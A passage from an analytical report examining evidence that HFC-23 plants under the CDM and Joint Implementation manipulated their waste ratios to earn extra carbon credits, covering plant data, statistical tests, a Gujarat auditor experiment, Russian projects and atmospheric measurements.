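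This comparison is better evidence than the clustering because it requires fewer assumptions. An analyst who suspects the eleven steady plants has to guess how they would have run without credits, using only a few years of older figures that the plants compiled themselves. At projects 151 and 1105, the same plant ran with and without the incentive, presumably with the same reactor, staff and gas meters, and the incentive returned on a date that the UN had fixed when the crediting period began. According to Carbon Market Watch, the ratio fell when the credits stopped and rose when they resumed, which a slow trend in either direction could not produce.

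At its production cap, Changshu Haike would generate 297 tonnes of HFC-23 a year with a waste ratio of 1.64%, and 199 tonnes with a ratio of 1.1%. The 98-tonne difference is worth 1.14 million credits, or $11.4 million at $10 each, of which the plant would keep about $4 million after the Chinese tax.

The 1.1% is puzzling. In 2002 to 2004, when the plant also earned no credits, its ratio was between 1.64% and 1.87%. If the credit-free months of 2008–09 simply showed how the plant ran without credits to earn, the ratio should have returned to about that level, but it was a third lower than in the plant's best earlier year. It was also below 1.4%, which the panel took from a 2005 IPCC report as best practice. The panel thought ratios between 1% and 1.4% might be possible and that plants might have improved since then.

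Technical progress is the simplest answer. Managers may have learned by 2008 how to run the plant at a 1.1% waste ratio but had no reason to do so while credits were available. In that case the credits kept the plant's waste from falling, rather than pushing it above its historical level, and the plant collected credits for HFC-23 it could have avoided making. This is a milder accusation than saying the plant deliberately made extra waste, but the effect on the atmosphere is the same, because the buyers of those credits could emit more.

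The two plants are also a small and atypical sample. Both had past ratios well below the 3.21% average, and both could sell refrigerant without the help of credits. Most other plants stopped producing at their caps, which left no credit-free production to compare. Later periods would have added to the evidence. Quimobásicos had a second credit-free stretch of 45 days, from 30 April to 13 June 2009, but the UN did not finish processing the report covering it until August 2011. Changshu Haike earned 93% of its credits for the year from May 2010 in the first six months, so most of the next six must have been credit-free.

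### Month by month at Quimobásicos

The Mexican plant's reports complicate its half of the evidence. Quimobásicos (2007) and Quimobásicos (2008) cover the same three months in successive years, and the plant could earn credits in both periods. The table gives the ratio for each month. The last two columns are calculations from the reported tonnages.

| Period | Waste ratio | HCFC-22, tonnes per day | HFC-23 above (+) or below (−) the creditable limit, tonnes |
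|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2006 to 30 January 2007 | 2.42% | 24.3 | −0.2 |
| 31 January to 27 February 2007 | 2.10% | 20.8 | −2.0 |
| 28 February to 30 March 2007 | 1.77% | 17.5 | −3.6 |
| 31 December 2007 to 30 January 2008 | 2.46% | 22.9 | +0.2 |
| 31 January to 28 February 2008 | 2.32% | 25.9 | −0.9 |
| 29 February to 30 March 2008 | 2.58% | 25.1 | +1.1 |

In early 2007 the plant's waste ratio was below the cut-off in all three months, which contradicts Carbon Market Watch's statement that it was above the cut-off whenever the plant could earn credits. Quimobásicos applied the limit month by month, so a high ratio in one month could not make up for a low one in another. The plant lost about 68,000 credits as a result, worth $680,000 at $10 each. A manager who was maximising credits and could control the ratio would have avoided this loss.

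A year later, the ratio for the full quarter was 2.46%, just above the cut-off. Managers at Quimobásicos may therefore have done the same as those at project 449, learning what the ratio was worth and then raising it. But output was also higher in 2008, and the ratio had fallen with output in 2007. The plant's ratio had already fallen to 1.77% in a month when it could earn credits, so a low ratio in a fortnight without credits does not by itself show that credits were controlling it.

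### Load, catalysts and new equipment

Any of the panel's ordinary reasons for a changing waste ratio, such as load or catalyst age, could explain a fall. To explain this pattern, they would also have to make the ratio fall when plants could not earn credits and then rise again.

For project 151, load is the most serious alternative explanation for the lower waste ratio. Between January and March 2007, daily output fell by 28% and the ratio by 0.65 percentage points. If the plant also slowed down in the first half of June 2008, after it had used up its credits, the lower load could have reduced the ratio without any change in the operator's intent. Carbon Market Watch compared the ratios without adjusting for output. Load is a much weaker explanation at Changshu Haike, where output stayed in its usual range for all five months.

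A catalyst wears gradually, and a plant replaces it all at once. Catalysts could explain the figures at Changshu Haike only if the plant installed a much better one around 1 December 2008 and lost the benefit around 1 May 2009. That is possible, but it would then be a coincidence that both dates match the credit calendar.

A better reactor could explain a lasting drop in the waste ratio, but not a ratio that goes back up in May. In a separate query to the panel, *Use of historical data if the key components of a HCFC-22 plants*, Carbon Market Watch asked whether a plant that had replaced its reactor and control equipment in 2009 because of normal wear should still use its old ratio or switch to the 1.5% default for plants without adequate records.

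The panel did describe one way equipment could produce the pattern. An operator could retire the production line the plant had based its claim on and run a newer one with a different ratio, and the monitoring reports would not show this. A plant with two lines could also run the wasteful one while it was earning credits and the efficient one afterwards. The ratio would then change without anyone adjusting a reactor, but the choice of line would still depend on whether the plant was earning credits.

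A change in measurement could also explain the low ratio. The UN approved a revised monitoring plan for Changshu Haike on 7 November 2008, 24 days before the credit-free period began. The revision covered continuous metering of HCFC-22 and weekly instead of monthly purity tests. But in comments on a tracked-changes draft that UNFCCC published, the plant's staff said most of the changes described what they already did. A new measuring method would also have kept the ratio low after April.

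Unlike these explanations, the saving in raw materials, especially fluorine, applies all the time. If it were the main influence, ratios would always be as low as the equipment allowed, and would not stop falling at the cut-off. At Changshu Haike's cap, running at 1.1% instead of 1.64% saves raw material for about 121 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth at most $240,000, and about $0.1 million in furnace running costs, on Carbon Market Watch's estimate. But it also loses the plant the $4 million in after-tax credits. The saving becomes decisive only when the credits stop, so it helps to explain why the ratio fell in December.

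### Gas that never reached the furnace

None of these explanations addresses a weakness in how plants calculated the ratio. The plants metered the HFC-23 that entered the furnace, added any they sold, and divided the total by HCFC-22 output, without measuring HFC-23 at the reactor. This calculation left out vented gas, so a plant that vented part of its HFC-23 would report a lower ratio even if its reactor ran exactly as before.

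A plant in a credit-free period had a motive to vent HFC-23, because burning the gas cost money and earned nothing. Venting could also happen by accident. Changshu Haike's monitoring plan gave staff two options if the furnace failed, and one was to release the waste gas directly. If the plant was still forming HFC-23 at 1.64% of output, it would have had to vent a third of it to report 1.1%.

If the plant vented the HFC-23, its reactor made as much of it without credits as with them, and the credits had paid for real reductions. Deliberate venting looks less likely because the panel observed that some plants kept destroying HFC-23 beyond their caps, when they could not claim credits for it. The furnace's records would be a better check for Changshu Haike itself. The plant logged the furnace's natural gas, steam and electricity every month, so a long shutdown should be visible there.

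At Quimobásicos, storage causes a similar problem. The plant collected its waste gas in a tank and burned it in batches to save steam and power. In January 2008 its plasma furnace ran for 334 hours and destroyed about 1.26 tonnes of HFC-23 per day of running. The plant formed about 0.56 tonnes a day, or nearly 8 tonnes over a fortnight. If one day's worth of burning was delayed until after 13 June, the reported ratio for the credit-free period would fall by 16%, from 2.46% to about 2.07%. A 14-day period is too short to rule this out. At Changshu Haike the period lasted five months, so for storage to explain the drop, the plant would have needed to store a third of everything it formed in that time.

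### Choosing the best reading

The ratios may also have clustered because plants chose which measurements to report. A plant's HFC-23 figure depended on the purity of its waste gas, which staff measured by analysing samples. In November 2010 the panel suggested this explanation, noting that AM0001 did not stop plants from measuring the concentration several times and picking the value they found "most attractive".

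The rules at individual plants left room for overstatement. At Changshu Haike, staff analysed one sample a week, averaged the results over the month, and repeated an analysis "in case of doubt regarding its veracity". An analyst who doubts low readings more often than high ones will overstate the purity without inventing a number. This gains credits for a plant slightly short of its cut-off, but not for one already over it. Across many plants, it would move ratios from just below the limit to just above it.

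Figures from Quimobásicos suggest how large the effect could be. The standard deviation of its purity readings within a month was 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points in early 2007 and 1.0 to 1.4 in early 2008. Reporting purity one standard deviation too high would raise the calculated HFC-23 by 1% to 3%, and a ratio of 2.44% by 0.03 to 0.08 points. That is enough to lift a plant just below its limit over it, and to make an uneven series look steadier.

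Quimobásicos also had a reason to want consistent readings. As a precaution, it calculated its credits from the average purity minus one standard deviation, so scattered readings reduced its income. In the first quarter of 2008, this deduction reduced its credits by about 9,000. Dropping a stray reading would have recovered some of them, though there is no evidence that the plant did so. The smaller scatter in 2008 may have come from a process change that let less air into the gas.

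Selective measurement could therefore account for part of the clustering, which makes the clustering weaker evidence of how managers ran their reactors. But it cannot explain the credit-free months at Changshu Haike. The plant's waste gas was about 90% HFC-23 in 2002 to 2004, and no reading can exceed 100%. Even if staff had overstated the purity as much as possible while credits were available, a true ratio of 1.1% would have appeared as at most about 1.2%, well below the 1.64% cut-off.

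## How strong the statistical evidence was

In its 2010 request, Carbon Market Watch graphed the plants' waste ratios against their cut-offs and found 11 of 17 plants at or just above them. It wrote that chance was "statistically very unlikely" to produce this, but did not calculate a probability. Instead, it reasoned sensibly but informally that most plants' ratios had varied far more in 2000–2004.

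If anyone ran a formal test, it was probably Schneider in his 2011 journal article. He writes in the abstract that plants made "significantly less HFC-23" when they could claim no credits, but he gives no probability or margin of error there, and "significantly" may only mean "much". Raphael Calel, an economist at the London School of Economics, called the evidence "compelling" in a comment on Schneider's article, also without citing a test. The 2010 data contained only two fully credit-free reports, which is very little data for a formal test.

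Munnings and colleagues wrote in 2016 that statistical tests were needed but that too little public data existed for them. They were asking whether the projects had reduced emissions overall. Answering that would have required data on plants outside the scheme, longer emission histories and the cost of destroying the gas. A test for clustering needs only the plants' reported ratios and their limits, so an analyst could have tried one with the 163 monitoring reports.

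### Counting the excess near a limit

Clustering, which economists call bunching, is an unusually large number of reported values just on the profitable side of a limit. Economists often look for it in tax returns, where people report incomes just under a threshold. They estimate how many values would have been near the limit without the rule and compare that with the actual number.

For the HFC-23 plants, an analyst would first subtract each plant's cut-off from its reported ratio, so that every plant's limit is at zero, and then count the reports in narrow bands, perhaps 0.1 percentage points wide. The analyst would set aside the bands nearest the limit, fit a smooth curve to the counts in the others, and extend the curve across the gap. In an invented example, if the curve predicts 8 reports in the band just above the limit and there are 40, the excess is 32. To estimate the margin of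 error, the analyst would repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data, drawing whole plants each time because successive reports from one plant resemble each other.

The method assumes that without the rule the counts would vary smoothly across the cut-offs. This is doubtful because AM0001 based the cut-offs on past ratios, so many plants would have been near them anyway. The curve would not account for this clustering and would therefore overstate the excess.

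The excess also doesn't show where the extra reports came from. A plant whose ratio falls from 3.3% and stops at 3% adds as much to the cluster as one that raises its ratio from 2.7% to 3%, but only the second made more waste than before.

### The sign test

A simpler test ignores how far each value is from the limit and counts how many are on each side. If a value is equally likely to be above or below, the chance that five out of five are above is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32, which is 3.1%. Researchers commonly treat anything under 5% as hard to explain by luck.

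The waste ratio does not have an equal chance of being above or below the cut-off, however, because for plants under the 3% ceiling the cut-off is the lowest of three annual ratios. If the credits changed nothing and a plant's ratio varied randomly from year to year without a trend, a later year would be the lowest of the four only a quarter of the time, so it would be above the cut-off 75% of the time. The probability that all five plants would be above their cut-offs is then 0.75⁵, or 24%.

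Carbon Market Watch describes 14 of the 17 plants as usually at or above their cut-offs when they could earn credits. If each plant had a 50% chance of this, 14 or more would do so 0.6% of the time. If each had a 75% chance, it would happen 35% of the time, and the expected number would be about 13. The chance is higher still for plants whose past ratios were well over 3%, because of the 3% ceiling on cut-offs. Technical progress lowers the chance, but the count of plants above their cut-offs is weak evidence of gaming at best.

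### How close, and how steady

The better evidence is how close the ratios were to the cut-offs and how little they changed. The clearest example is project 306, Changshu 3F Zhonghao in China, which had a cut-off of 2.88%. Its developers wrote in the design document that the plant would probably destroy more HFC-23 than it could claim credits for, because its ratio had been above 2.88% in all three base years. According to EIA, the ratio was 2.90% in 2007 and 2.89% in 2008, 2009 and 2010. At the plant's expected 10.4 million credits a year, a difference of 0.01 percentage points is about 3 tonnes of HFC-23 out of some 890.

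Other plants' base years show roughly how much the ratio normally varies. The highest and lowest annual ratios in 2002–2004 were 0.23 percentage points apart at Changshu Haike, 0.22 at Shandong Dongyue and 0.09 at Quimobásicos. The gap at project 306 was 0.01 over four years of credits.

The variation at other plants gives a rough idea of how strong this evidence could be. Shandong Dongyue's three ratios have a standard deviation of 0.11 points. If project 306's ratio had varied that much, following a bell curve, the chance of it falling between 2.88% and 2.90% would be at most 7% in a given year and at most about 1 in 36,000 for four years in a row. With Quimobásicos's smaller standard deviation of 0.047 points, those limits would be 17% and about 1 in 1,200.

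These odds overstate the evidence of gaming because they treat the four years as independent. A reactor that runs at one setting for years will give similar ratios each year. If the years are fully dependent, the four carry no more information than one, and the chance stays at 7 to 17%. Three base years are also too few to measure normal variation well. In addition, Carbon Market Watch had chosen project 306 as an illustration because its pattern was so clear.

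The 2000–2004 figures are yearly, while most of the later ones cover monitoring periods of a few weeks to several months. Ratios should vary more over short periods than over whole years, because brief ups and downs have less time to cancel out. Steady ratios over short periods are therefore more surprising than they look in the graphs.

Differences in record-keeping could produce the opposite error. The base years came before the scheme's metering rules, so some of their variation may come from poor measurement. According to the CDM Meth Panel, a few plants later stored HFC-23 while their furnaces were down, and their reports counted it as destroyed in that period. This keeps the reported ratio steady through a breakdown.

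### The two credit-free plants

Both plants that ran without credits had lower ratios in their credit-free reports, but this would happen by chance 25% of the time. A better test uses all of each plant's reports. If a plant filed eight reports and their order were random, the one credit-free report would have the lowest ratio one time in eight. The chance of this happening at two such plants would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The size of the drop at Changshu Haike is further evidence. Its credit-free ratio of 1.1% was 0.54 percentage points below its lowest base-year ratio, more than twice the gap between its lowest and highest base-year ratios.

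EIA overstated the effect on credits. It wrote that the plant's ratio was "approximately 200% higher" when it could earn credits, and that the plant received around twice as many credits as it would have under optimised conditions. A 200% increase from 1.1% would put the ratio at 3.3%, but the CDM Meth Panel's chart of the plant's ratios goes no higher than 2.5%. AM0001 also gave credits only up to the 1.64% cut-off, so the plant earned about 1.5 times as many as it would have at 1.1%.

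The evidence from Quimobásicos is weaker than it looked in 2010. Munnings and colleagues examined 12 projects and found only two, project 767 and Quimobásicos, where monthly HCFC-22 output dropped below 25% of its average after the plant reached the cap. If output at Quimobásicos was that low in June 2008, the reduced load might alone explain the fall in its ratio. That would leave Changshu Haike as the only clean comparison.

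### A small sample, examined after the fact

There were only 17 plants, and they were not independent. Most were in China, where they sold into the same refrigerant market and paid the same tax on credits. The World Bank's carbon fund had contracted to buy credits from both project 11 and project 306, and consultants or checking firms that worked for several plants could have given them all the same advice. If the 11 clustered plants amounted to four groups that each made one decision, even a sign test with equal chances would give a probability of 1 in 16 instead of 1 in 2,048.

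How much the similarity between plants matters depends on its cause. If a consultant told several managers to keep their ratios just over the cut-off, the plants are not separate pieces of evidence, but the accusation of gaming is still true. A shared market or method of analysing gas samples would be an innocent explanation for the similarity.

Carbon Market Watch also looked at the data before deciding which patterns mattered. It examined ratios, yearly output, daily output, credit-free periods and the trend over time, and an analyst who tries enough comparisons will find something odd in any data set. The definitions were also flexible. Nobody fixed in advance how close "just above" the cut-off had to be, and EIA counted 13 such plants while the request had named 11. The panel counted 12 plants that stopped production at the cap, but only two of the 12 projects that Munnings and colleagues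 studied met their stricter condition.

Still, Carbon Market Watch was looking for behaviour that AM0001's drafters and TEAP had already warned about, so it did not invent its hypothesis to fit the graphs. But it chose its exact measures after seeing them.

New data would have been a fairer test. In 2010 an analyst could have predicted a low waste ratio for Quimobásicos's second credit-free period, which fell before the accusation became public, and then checked the prediction once the UN had processed the report. Changshu Haike's later credit-free months would be less useful, because by then its managers knew outsiders were watching the ratio.

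### Three different claims

People who discussed the plants often moved between three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that the credit rule influenced the reported numbers. The steady ratios at project 306 and the drop at Changshu Haike support this well, even without a formal test, because they match limits and dates that have no chemical significance.

A stronger claim is that managers ran the plants to earn credits. In the 2010 request, Carbon Market Watch offered this as "a possible explanation" of the ratios. By May 2011, CDM Watch (2011), as the group was then called, stated as a finding that plants were "intentionally operated in a manner to maximize the production of offset credits". EIA had already called the evidence of intent at some plants "indisputable". The monitoring reports do not settle the question, because staff could have made the numbers follow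 the rule by picking the most favourable gas readings, without changing how they ran the reactor. Evidence of intent would have to come from operating logs, internal messages or staff. In its summary for the CDM Executive Board, the panel treated judging the operators' behaviour as outside its remit.

The statistics provide almost no evidence on the most serious claim, that an operator broke a rule. AM0001 limited the credits a plant could earn but not the HFC-23 it could make, so a manager who held the ratio at the cut-off was claiming what the formula allowed. It also did not forbid choosing the best of several gas readings. To prove a breach, an investigator would need a figure the operator knew was false, such as a record of HCFC-22 that the plant never made.

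### A case where someone measured again

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how an outsider can find out what caused a cluster. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the readings to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take all the required samples.

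Near the end of the two-year study, the researchers sent independent engineers on unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The table gives the results for dust and soot from boiler chimneys at plants under the ordinary system. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The last row is the difference between the other two.

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Independent re-measurement |
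|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Duflo and colleagues considered three explanations for the cluster just under the limit. Auditors might have made up the readings. Plants might have saved money by cleaning their emissions just enough to comply. Or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that plants could narrowly meet. In the last two cases, the engineers would have found a similar cluster, but their readings were widely spread, so the researchers concluded that auditors were fabricating data. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did.

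The researchers had also changed the audit system for about half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, re-measured a fifth of their readings and, in the second year, paid more for accuracy. Auditors under these terms were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment can't show which change mattered most. The exact percentages in the table may also not apply to every plant, because the researchers chose the ordinary plants for re-measurement partly to include auditors who worked under both systems.

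The HFC-23 clusters have the same three possible causes: staff selected the readings, managers adjusted the reactor, or AM0001 set the limit at the level where the plant already ran. Duflo and colleagues list carbon offset verification among the markets where the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. But the comparison with Gujarat is limited, because some auditors there probably took no measurements, while an HFC-23 plant had to pass its gas through two meters.

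An inspector could have tested the first explanation by arriving unannounced at project 306 and measuring the gas leaving the reactor. If the true ratio was not close to 2.89%, the plant's figures were wrong. If it was close, the inspector would still have had to find out whether the reactor could run at a lower ratio, as the credit-free months at Changshu Haike showed for that plant.

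## Two outside checks: Russian plants and measurements of the air

Nobody re-measured the waste gas at the CDM plants the way engineers in Gujarat re-measured chimney smoke, but there are two other kinds of outside evidence. At chemical plants in Russia, the limits on creditable waste ended while the plants were earning credits, so analysts could compare the waste before and after. Atmospheric scientists have also estimated global HFC-23 emissions from air samples, which don't depend on any plant's meters.

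### Joint Implementation

The Russian plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in countries that had emission targets. When a Russian project cut emissions by a tonne, Russia could issue a credit and sell it to another country with a target, but it had to cancel one of its own emission allowances in exchange. Almost 872 million of these credits existed by March 2015, about a third of all Kyoto offset credits, according to Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*

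In theory, cancelling the allowance protected the climate against false credits. If a project claimed too much, its host country would run short of allowances and have to cut emissions elsewhere. But Russia's industry had shrunk so much after the fall of the Soviet Union that the country held a large surplus of allowances and could cancel some without having to cut emissions.

Russia also supervised its own projects. A host country could use an international committee, but it could also approve projects and issue credits without it, and 97% of credits were issued that way, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015). From September 2011, the Russian economy ministry approved projects after an accredited checking firm had given a favourable opinion, according to a project document from the chemical company HaloPolymer Perm (2011). The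 plants did not need approval from a body like the CDM's Executive Board to change how they calculated their credits.

### Two sites, three projects, four production lines

The main study of these plants is *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015), published in *Nature Climate Change*. Schneider had already studied the CDM plants.

Press reports disagree about how many plants the study covered. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names two, and Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) gives "at least two". Davis (2015) gives three in *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds*. Yeo gives four, as does the news agency AFP in *Credit scheme backfired, hiking greenhouse gases, study finds* (2015).

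The reports count different things. The two factory sites, at Kirovo-Chepetsk and Perm, each make HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment that was counted as 23,900 times as warming as carbon dioxide. Schneider and Kollmuss treat these four production lines as four plants, but the operators registered them as three projects. Kirovo-Chepetsk put both gases into one project, while Perm separated them because it had past records of its HFC-23 waste but none for SF6. Three lines also lost their limits, and Davis seems to have meant those.

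| Production line | Project | Limits on creditable waste | When waste rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirovo-Chepetsk, HFC-23 | RU1000201 | dropped in June 2011 | second quarter of 2011 |
| Kirovo-Chepetsk, SF6 | RU1000201 | dropped in June 2011 | second quarter of 2011 |
| Perm, HFC-23 | RU1000202 | dropped in June 2011 | second quarter of 2011 |
| Perm, SF6 | RU1000309 | never any | 2008 |

The three projects received 54 million credits, or 6% of those issued under Joint Implementation by April 2014.

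### What happened without the limits

For 2008 and 2009, the two older projects calculated their credits with version 5.2 of AM0001, which set the same kind of limits that the CDM plants faced. In June 2011, more than a year after CDM Watch asked the UN to tighten those limits, the Russian operators dropped them and backdated the change to 1 January 2010. Joint Implementation credits were then selling for more than €10. A tonne of HFC-23 above the limit, which had earned nothing before, now earned about €117,000, and a tonne of SF6 earned about €239,000.

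Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste rose abruptly on all three lines in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high, above both the plants' past levels and their own projections. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, not from higher production.

The earlier ratios of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 at Kirovo-Chepetsk were low. The plant's project document, *Совместная утилизация выбросов хладона-23 и гексафторида серы* (Завод полимеров КЧХК, 2009), gives a range of 1.06 to 1.59%, and an SF6 loss of about 2%. Staff had worked to reduce HFC-23 to save raw material. In 2006 the plant made 16,488 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 231.9 tonnes of HFC-23, a ratio of 1.41%. At that output, each additional percentage point would add 165 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, or 1.9 million credits if credits were not capped. The plant had originally expected about 1 million credits a year from HFC-23 and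 SF6 together.

The change at Perm's SF6 line is harder to judge. Scientific American reports that waste SF6 was 16.9% of useful SF6 between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2% before the plant could earn credits. HaloPolymer Perm put its earlier losses at 13 to 30% of output, which would make 16.9% normal. But the company had never measured its SF6 waste before the project. It planned to collect the missing "historical" data during the project's first three years, so it would be measuring its baseline while already expecting to earn credits.

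National figures favour a lower starting loss rate for SF6 at Perm. The Perm project document gives reductions equal to about 98 tonnes of SF6 in 2008, which implies output of some 580 tonnes at a loss rate of 16.9%. A 13% loss on the same output would be 75 tonnes, but Russia reported total SF6 emissions of only 28 to 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007. However, Perm's annual output varied between 20 and 800 tonnes, and Russia's national figures have problems too. The Kirovo-Chepetsk line shows that a loss of 2% was technically possible. Perm's SF6 remains the weakest of the four cases because the incentive and the first measurements began at the same time.

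Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four lines received 28 to 33 million excess credits, which is 66 to 79% of the credits issued for periods without limits. That implies a total of about 42 million credits, of which 9 to 14 million were justified, so the plants received roughly three to five times as many as they should have.

### A new account of the past

The operators also revised their account of the years before the credits began. According to the original documents, both sites already burned some HFC-23 in older furnaces, along with other, more toxic waste. Kirovo-Chepetsk burned 134.0 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2006, vented 83.7 and sold 14.2. Only burning the vented gas would be a new reduction, and it would earn about 0.98 million credits a year.

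In 2011 both projects declared this information inaccurate, and according to the new documents, no HFC-23 was burned before the projects began. For a year like 2006, that would raise the claim to about 2.5 million credits with no change in the reactor. DNV had confirmed the original account, and another checking firm, Bureau Veritas Certification, confirmed the new one. Russia's national emissions report supports the original account, since it also records some recovery of HFC-23 before the projects.

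### Why removing a limit is a better test

When a limit on credited waste is removed, an analyst can compare each production line with itself before and after. Clustering, by contrast, requires guessing how the plants would have run without the limit. A reactor already running at its natural ratio of waste to product would carry on as before, because changing the crediting formula doesn't affect the chemistry. If a manager had been keeping waste down only because more of it earned nothing, waste should go up. The ratio moved in the opposite direction at Changshu Haike, where it fell when the credits stopped.

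The backdating makes the comparison better because nobody could go back and make extra waste in 2010. The waste amounts from January 2010 to March 2011 still show how the plants ran when managers expected the limits to apply.

The timing is weaker evidence here than at Changshu Haike, because the Russian operators chose it, whereas the UN had fixed Changshu Haike's credit calendar in advance. A Russian plant that expected more waste for a technical reason, such as customers wanting purer SF6, would also have wanted the limits gone. That could explain a rise on one line, but it is unlikely to explain why three lines, making two different products at two sites, all changed in the same quarter. By 2015 both sites had the HaloPolymer name, so the three rises may come from a single management decision. That would leave fewer independent observations, but a decision to make more waste for credits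 would still be gaming.

Changes in record-keeping are harder to rule out, because the operators introduced new monitoring plans when they dropped the limits and may have begun counting waste differently. But picking the most favourable gas samples could not have produced the whole increase. The waste gas at Kirovo-Chepetsk was 72% HFC-23 by volume, or about 84% by mass if its inert gases were mostly nitrogen, so even a reading of 100% would have raised the calculated HFC-23 by only about a fifth.

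False figures could have produced an increase of any size, and some figures in the reports cannot be true. In certain periods the two older projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had formed, or negative leaks. From 2012 the Perm project stopped reporting how much HFC-23 it formed. Bureau Veritas did not catch these problems. If the operators invented the numbers, the credits were still excessive, but the reactors may have run just as before. Russia's public registry also has no monitoring report for HFC-23 at Perm covering January to March 2011, the last quarter before the rise, so the comparison there depends mainly on 2010. The companies did not respond to questions from Nature.

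Russia's national emissions report doesn't match the plants' figures, so it doesn't work as a check on them. It shows about 3 tonnes of HFC-23 emitted per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 in every year from 2007 to 2009, but that ratio should have dropped in 2008, when the projects started burning the gas. For SF6, reported emissions fell by 24 tonnes between 2007 and 2008, while project operators claimed to be destroying 93 to 199 tonnes a year.

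### Working out emissions from the air

Air samples give an estimate that no plant or government has compiled, much as chip counts and electricity records might for training compute. HFC-23 lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere, so it spreads around the world and accumulates. Scientists can measure how fast the total is growing, add the small amount that breaks down each year, and so get the amount that factories and other sources must have released:

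emissions in a year = increase in the atmosphere + amount broken down

*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) uses measurements from five remote stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania, where instruments analyse the air up to 12 times a day. In 2018 the average concentration of HFC-23 was 31.1 parts per trillion and rising by 1.1 parts per trillion a year.

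One part per trillion of HFC-23 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the increase in 2018 was about 13,600 tonnes. About 1,700 tonnes more broke down, so emissions were about 15,300 tonnes. Stanley and colleagues estimated 15,900 tonnes, plus or minus 900. They used a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes, four bands of latitude by three layers of height, to find the emissions that best reproduced the concentrations at the stations.

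Air measurements show that the furnaces did run during the credit years. Earlier estimates from such measurements, which Stanley and colleagues cite, put global emissions at 13,300 tonnes in 2006 and 9,600 in 2009, after many CDM plants had started burning their gas. Cuts in rich countries also contributed to the fall. Between 2009 and 2012, the air measurements agreed with an estimate based on reported HCFC-22 output and the destruction that CDM plants reported.

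However, air measurements can't detect extra HFC-23 that a manager makes and then burns, because the gas never reaches the air. The stations would record the same concentrations whether a plant burned 200 tonnes or 300. They can test a claim that a plant destroyed its waste, but not whether it made more than necessary.

### The waste ratio by subtraction

Plants outside the CDM mostly vented their HFC-23, so their waste did reach the air. That allows an estimate of their waste ratio, which could show how plants run without credits. Two teams of atmospheric scientists provided the numbers, Montzka and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, and Carbon Market Watch compared their results in its follow-up note of 2010. The calculation is:

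w = (global HFC-23 emissions − rich countries' HFC-23 emissions) ÷ (developing countries' HCFC-22 output − CDM plants' HCFC-22 output)

Montzka and colleagues calculated a ratio of 3.7% for 2006 to 2008, which makes CDM plants running at about 3% look fairly efficient. That calculation used global emissions of 13,500 tonnes, but Miller and colleagues estimated 10,300 tonnes for 2007 and 10,100 for 2008. With the lower emissions, the same formula gives 2.86%, which makes the CDM plants look slightly wasteful.

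If both results are three-year averages, the gap between them implies that the uncredited plants made about 260,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. An error of 1,000 tonnes in global emissions would move the ratio by about 0.4 percentage points. Even the margins of 600 to 800 tonnes that Stanley and colleagues give for this period are enough to hide most of the differences between plants that analysts disputed.

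Carbon Market Watch thought the lower figure more believable. It had an interest in saying so, having accused the CDM plants, but it also had good technical reasons. Uncredited plants were mostly newer, and newer plants tend to waste less. Few uncredited plants would have been swing plants, whose ratios were about half a percentage point higher in the CDM data. Montzka and colleagues' figures give 2.9% for 2000 to 2005, and there is no obvious reason why the ratio should have jumped after that. The later estimates that Stanley and colleagues cite also support the lower figure, because a fall from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009 is easier to reconcile with about 10,000 in the years between than with 13,500.

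Several other errors affect the result, and they don't all push it in the same direction:

| Source of error | Effect on the calculated ratio |
|---|---|
| CDM plants vented some HFC-23, although the method assumes they burned it all | too high |
| Governments reported too little HCFC-22 output | too high |
| Rich countries reported emissions using a default waste ratio of 4%, from a 1994 study | too low |
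| Chinese plants stored HFC-23 in tanks while waiting for furnaces | too low during storage, too high if they later released it |

Some CDM plants' monitoring data suggest that they vented the HFC-23 that could not earn credits. The odd HCFC-22 totals for 2002 are a reason to suspect that governments under-reported. Plants may also have released stored HFC-23 around 2006 to 2008, when it became clear that the stored gas would not earn credits. This would have raised emissions in the years that Montzka and colleagues studied, but it is the most speculative of the three possibilities, and nobody knows how much gas was stored.

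None of this can test an individual plant. The drop in Changshu Haike's ratio, for example, amounts to about 98 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, or about 1% of global emissions in 2009, and the estimate of those emissions had a 6% margin of error. The plant was also supposed to burn the gas. Measurements taken closer to the source can narrow down where emissions come from. Stanley and colleagues mention aircraft observations over India in the summer of 2016, which suggested that the country's producers were venting a substantial part of their HFC-23. To check a single factory, a team would have to measure the air around it, separate its gas from that of its neighbours, and find out how much the furnace had burned.

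### Reported cuts that the air did not confirm

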